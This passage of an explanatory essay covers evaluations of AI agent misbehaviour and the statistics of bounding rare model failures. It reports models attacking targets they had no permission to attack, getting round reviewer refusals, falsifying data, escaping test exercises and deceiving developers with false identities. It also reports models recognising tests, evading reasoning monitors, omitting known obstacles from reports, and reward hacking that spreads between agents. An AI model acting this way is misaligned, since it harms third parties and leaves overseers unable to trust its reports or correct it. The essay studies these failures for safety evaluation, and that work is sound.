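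In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the hacking words remained about equally frequent throughout, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused their decline. The penalty didn't necessarily cause the increase in hacking, which can also happen in ordinary reinforcement learning when hacks earn high scores.

This result clearly favours the second hypothesis, at least when training penalises the evidence of a failure instead of the failure itself. A penalty based on the solutions might have had a different effect. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

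### New tests for GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI then turned the hardest of these problems into a test. It planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack in the surrounding infrastructure, and checked whether the model would attack it after failing at the real task.

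OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but that OpenAI built no training tasks to target this test. OpenAI wrote the second and third tests in the table after training had finished. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
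| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels (Apollo Research's test) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The large falls on new tests suggest that Astra learned something general. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, disagrees. The news site Transformer quotes him as saying that such falls to almost zero seem "indicative of whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI suppressed particular failures without removing their cause.

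The last row somewhat supports his view. For this test, OpenAI used both models to replay 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. These tasks cover a much wider range of situations than the other tests, and serious misbehaviour fell by only about half. Searches for login credentials, a generally less serious category, became more common. But an automatic monitor identified the misbehaviour, and Astra had only 34 serious cases. If some were false alarms, the real improvement could be larger.

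A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is stronger evidence for Greenblatt's view. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It sometimes created false identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

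OpenAI's planted target and AISI's exercise both test whether a model respects a limit that nobody has stated. Astra failed the first in 0% of runs and the second in 12%, so it hasn't learned a rule that reliably covers both. But there is no AISI result for GPT-5.6 Sol to compare with, so training may still have greatly reduced this failure.

Prompt injection shows a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On GPT-Red's hidden instructions, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested had extra safeguards, but the protection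 seems to have carried over only partly to outside attacks.

### How much can test recognition explain?

Apollo Research found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the lower of these settings. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

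If Astra recognised 41% of tests at random, its measured failure rate would fall by a factor of only 1.7. To get from Sol's 36% to Astra's 0.17% on the data-labelling test, still at random, Astra would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. But 41% could be nearly enough if Astra recognised the test in exactly the runs where it would otherwise have falsified data.

OpenAI checked this more directly on the replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of test recognition in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Test recognition that appears in the models' reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement on these tasks.

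Astra could still recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. It can solve harder problems than earlier models without written reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. OpenAI found that it was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. A lack of written signs is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise a test than it was for earlier models.

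Making tests more realistic reduces the problem without depending on what the model writes. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of recordings from the coding tasks, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulations appear fairly convincing, although Astra might notice clues that Sol missed.

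Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. It may have attacked outside targets because it thought the attacks would do no real harm. If so, the 12% would overstate the danger in real use. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described their surroundings as simulated and then attacked real targets.

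A model may also behave well because it thinks a monitor could catch it if it didn't, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. It would pass realistic tests and behave well in monitored use, but might misbehave where it expected no monitoring. OpenAI includes this kind of reasoning in a broader category it calls metagaming, which covers any reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the model's behaviour.

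In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) discusses OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that the new model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and scored similarly on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work.

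Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. His conclusion follows if recognising a test mostly improves a model's behaviour, as it did for o3. If it sometimes worsens behaviour, as it may have in AISI's exercises, similar scores could hide an improvement. OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The adjustment only partly reversed the decline, so protection that works against new attacks may not carry over fully to the next model.

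## What does a clean sample say about failures never seen?

Suppose a developer retrains a model, tests it on a million new inputs drawn at random and finds no failures. This result supports a numerical claim about the inputs that weren't drawn, though it doesn't prove the original requirement, which covered every input. A search that finds no failures doesn't support such a claim, because the inputs it tries aren't a random sample.

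### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails on a randomly drawn input. If the trials are independent, all $N$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty tests of n independent random samples would come out clean. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three.

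After a million clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the sample can't show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in a billion would take 3 billion clean tests.

The trials also have to be independent. A million prompts made by rewording 100 templates may be closer to 100 trials than to a million, because rewordings of the same template tend to pass or fail together. For 100 trials the bound is about 3%.

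If the judge catches only a share $s$ of the failures, the bound rises to $3/(sN)$. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests and warns that this monitor may miss some cases, so it treats its measured rates as lower bounds.

### The chance of any failure at all

Sometimes the developer needs to know how likely it is that the model will ever fail in use. Hubinger calculated this by assuming that, before testing, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With this uniform prior, the chance of passing $k$ steps in a row is

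$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Suppose the model has passed $m$ steps. The chance that it also passes the next $n$ is the chance of $m+n$ clean steps divided by the chance of $m$, which is $(m+1)/(m+n+1)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one failure in the next } n)=\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

When $m$ and $n$ are equal, this chance is about one half, so a model that has passed a million tests has about an even chance of failing at least once in its next million uses. The chance of at least one failure in its next billion uses is about 99.9%. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 99 clean tests for every future use.

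Hubinger got almost the same result for a deceptive model that misbehaves at random. Suppose the model succeeds only if it passes all $m$ tests and then misbehaves at least once in $n$ uses. If it behaves well at each step with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $q^m(1-q^n)$. This is largest when $q^n=m/(m+n)$, so a model that has passed the tests will misbehave at least once in the $n$ uses with probability $n/(m+n)$.

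The uniform prior is a strong assumption. It puts 99% of the probability on failure rates above 1% and none on a rate of exactly zero, which rules out a model that meets the for-all requirement. Suppose the prior instead puts half the probability on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. After a million clean steps, the chance of a failure in the next million is then about one in two million, compared with one in two under the uniform prior. The test results are the same in both cases, so to justify the lower figure the developer needs some other reason to think the model might never fail, such as an understanding of how it works.

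### Choosing a model with the sample

These calculations apply only if the sample played no part in choosing the model. A network that memorised the right answer to every training example would make no errors on those examples but could still fail on every other input.

The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed the scenario approach for designs chosen using a sample. The designer has $d$ numbers to set and a requirement that should hold in every possible case. Instead, the designer draws $N$ cases at random and picks the best design that satisfies all of them. The problem must be convex, which implies that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Let $V$ be the chance that a new random case violates the chosen design. In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved that

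$$P(V>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where the probability on the left is over the draw of the $N$ cases.

For example, suppose a developer has a finished classifier and sets its threshold just low enough to flag all 299 harmful prompts in a random sample. The developer sets only one number, so $d=1$ and the bound for ε = 0.01 is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%, the same as in the rule of three. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier flags at least 99% of harmful prompts drawn in the same way. If the developer had ten numbers to set, the same guarantee would take about 1,570 prompts.

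The number $d$ matters because a convex problem has at most $d$ sampled cases whose removal would change the solution. If one more case is drawn, making $N+1$, it can violate the old solution only if removing it would change the new one. Each of the $N+1$ cases was equally likely to be drawn last, so the average chance of a violation is at most $d/(N+1)$.

For a network with 7 billion parameters, $d$ is 7 billion. If the training set has a million examples, the sum includes every possible value of $i$ and equals 1, so the bound is trivial. A useful bound at ε = 0.01 would require roughly 700 billion examples. Even then the theorem wouldn't apply, because the training problem isn't convex and gradient descent may not find the best solution. A later version of the theory doesn't require convexity and counts the training examples that the solution turned out to depend on. But a network's parameters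 usually depend at least slightly on nearly every training example.

Developers can avoid this problem by freezing the network and testing it on a new sample. The rule of three then applies no matter how many parameters the network has. But once they retrain on a failure from that sample, they need another sample.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A chat model may refuse a prompt a thousand times and then comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to learn from prompts that haven't yet produced a failure. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour, and study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

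Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the largest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000 and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

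For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with results from far larger sets. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the riskiest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

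| Forecast | Trend in the ten riskiest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets helped, and when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

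Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. A smaller test used sampled replies, and in 75% of its cases the method correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The risk can also be spread across many prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

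The method assumes that the riskiest test prompts follow the same trend as the worse prompts still to come. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 would violate this assumption, because its behavior on prompts without the factors gives no information about its behavior on prompts with them.

### Estimating a probability from the model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how likely small transformers, given a random string of tokens, were to output a particular token that random testing would almost never produce. They ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs to find outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, then limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

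Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ in which the event is more common, then corrects for having done so:

$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event at }x]\Big].$$

In the bump network from the first section, violations occupy 0.0005 of the interval from 0 to 1. When samples come only from between 0.3 and 0.301, half of them are violations. Multiplying that half by 0.001, the fraction of the interval sampled, gives the correct estimate of 0.0005. But finding that range requires a search, and the estimate would miss a second bump outside it.

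Wu and Hilton's other main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), can estimate an event's probability without finding an input that causes it. It splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. The 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. For example, if each part takes the value needed for the event in one sample in 1,000, the combined estimate is one in a million, even if no sample had both.

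Such a method could work where a search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, about $2^{-256}$. Hubinger's penalty also requires probabilities for inputs that nobody can produce.

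In the experiments, importance sampling did better than QLD, and both beat random sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They did this partly because their error measure couldn't handle an estimate of zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods again without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events because it found no input that caused them. QLD avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more likely stages. For example, six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance give a one-in-a-million event. The method moves activations towards the event one stage at a time and multiplies the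 estimated probabilities. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's but varied more between tokens. The spread of errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across the methods.

The best method therefore depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. QLD did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. But neither activation method gives a guaranteed upper bound. QLD's independence assumption could be badly wrong for a model with a hidden trigger, and Parulekar and Liu's method may count activations that no text can produce. Both papers tested only single-token outputs from models with up to four layers, a much simpler setting than a large model carrying out a harmful plan.

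A trainer could also use a reliable estimate, by adjusting the model to lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that this is essentially adversarial training when the estimate uses importance sampling, since it then comes from failing inputs that a search has found. Lowering an estimate based on activations might reduce failures that no search can find.

### What a cheating rate of 0.8% covers

Measured failure rates for current AI agents come from much smaller samples of situations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate among 20 models, at 0.8%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

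The rate is an average over 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, with each variant run five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

An average of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Repeating a scenario helps to distinguish these patterns but adds no new situations. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks and Astra had never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations where it cheats would be 11%. They aren't a random sample, since Gray Swan's researchers designed them. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, which reduces the chance that developers train on them. The results are therefore more useful for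 comparing models than for forecasting how often Astra will cheat in use.

The failure rate can change greatly when the setting changes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread like this aren't independent, so the rule of three doesn't hold if each agent is counted as a separate trial.

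### When use differs from testing

All these methods need deployment to resemble testing. If inputs can be up to $r$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment can be up to $r$ times the rate in testing.

Suppose one question makes up one in 10 million test inputs and always causes a failure. A million random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the question then spreads online and makes up one in 1,000 real inputs, $r$ is 10,000. A billion uses would include a million failures, compared with the upper bound of 3,000 from the rule of three.

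If an input can't occur in testing, $r$ has no limit and a clean sample gives no bound. The same is true when a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating failure rates over a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a small probability. This keeps $r$ finite but may make it very large, so only an extremely small estimated failure rate would be reassuring.

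### When a low rate is enough

A low failure rate is enough when each failure does little damage and people can correct it. If a coding assistant gets one task in 1,000 wrong and each mistake wastes ten minutes, the mistakes in a million tasks waste about 170 hours. Developers can measure the lost time and retrain the assistant on its mistakes, as in Christiano's low-stakes settings.

Developers can also limit the damage a failure can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets perhaps every 12 hours. The company checks the system's actions and uses the results to keep training it, aiming to hold its error rate below a limit ε. The company must then show that errors at this rate can't add up to an unacceptable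 outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. One obstacle is that a model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them.

If a single failure would be catastrophic, even a very low failure rate $p$ may be too high. To keep the chance of any failure in $n$ uses below 1%, $p$ must be below about $0.01/n$. By the rule of three, showing this requires about $300n$ clean tests, or 300 billion tests for a billion uses.

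The problem is easier if serious harm can happen only after several failures. Hubinger found that if the chance of at least one failure is ε, the chance of at least $d$ failures is about $\varepsilon^d$. After 9 million clean tests, his uniform prior gives a 10% chance of at least one failure in the next million uses, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. This assumes that failures are independent once the failure rate is fixed, which is clearly false for Vaid's agents.

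Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use. A language model rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about serious incidents, so these shares aren't failure rates. But they suggest that an average failure rate over all tasks can mislead, because it combines minor failures with serious ones. A developer would need a separate estimate for actions that can't be undone, which probably make up only a small part of most tests.
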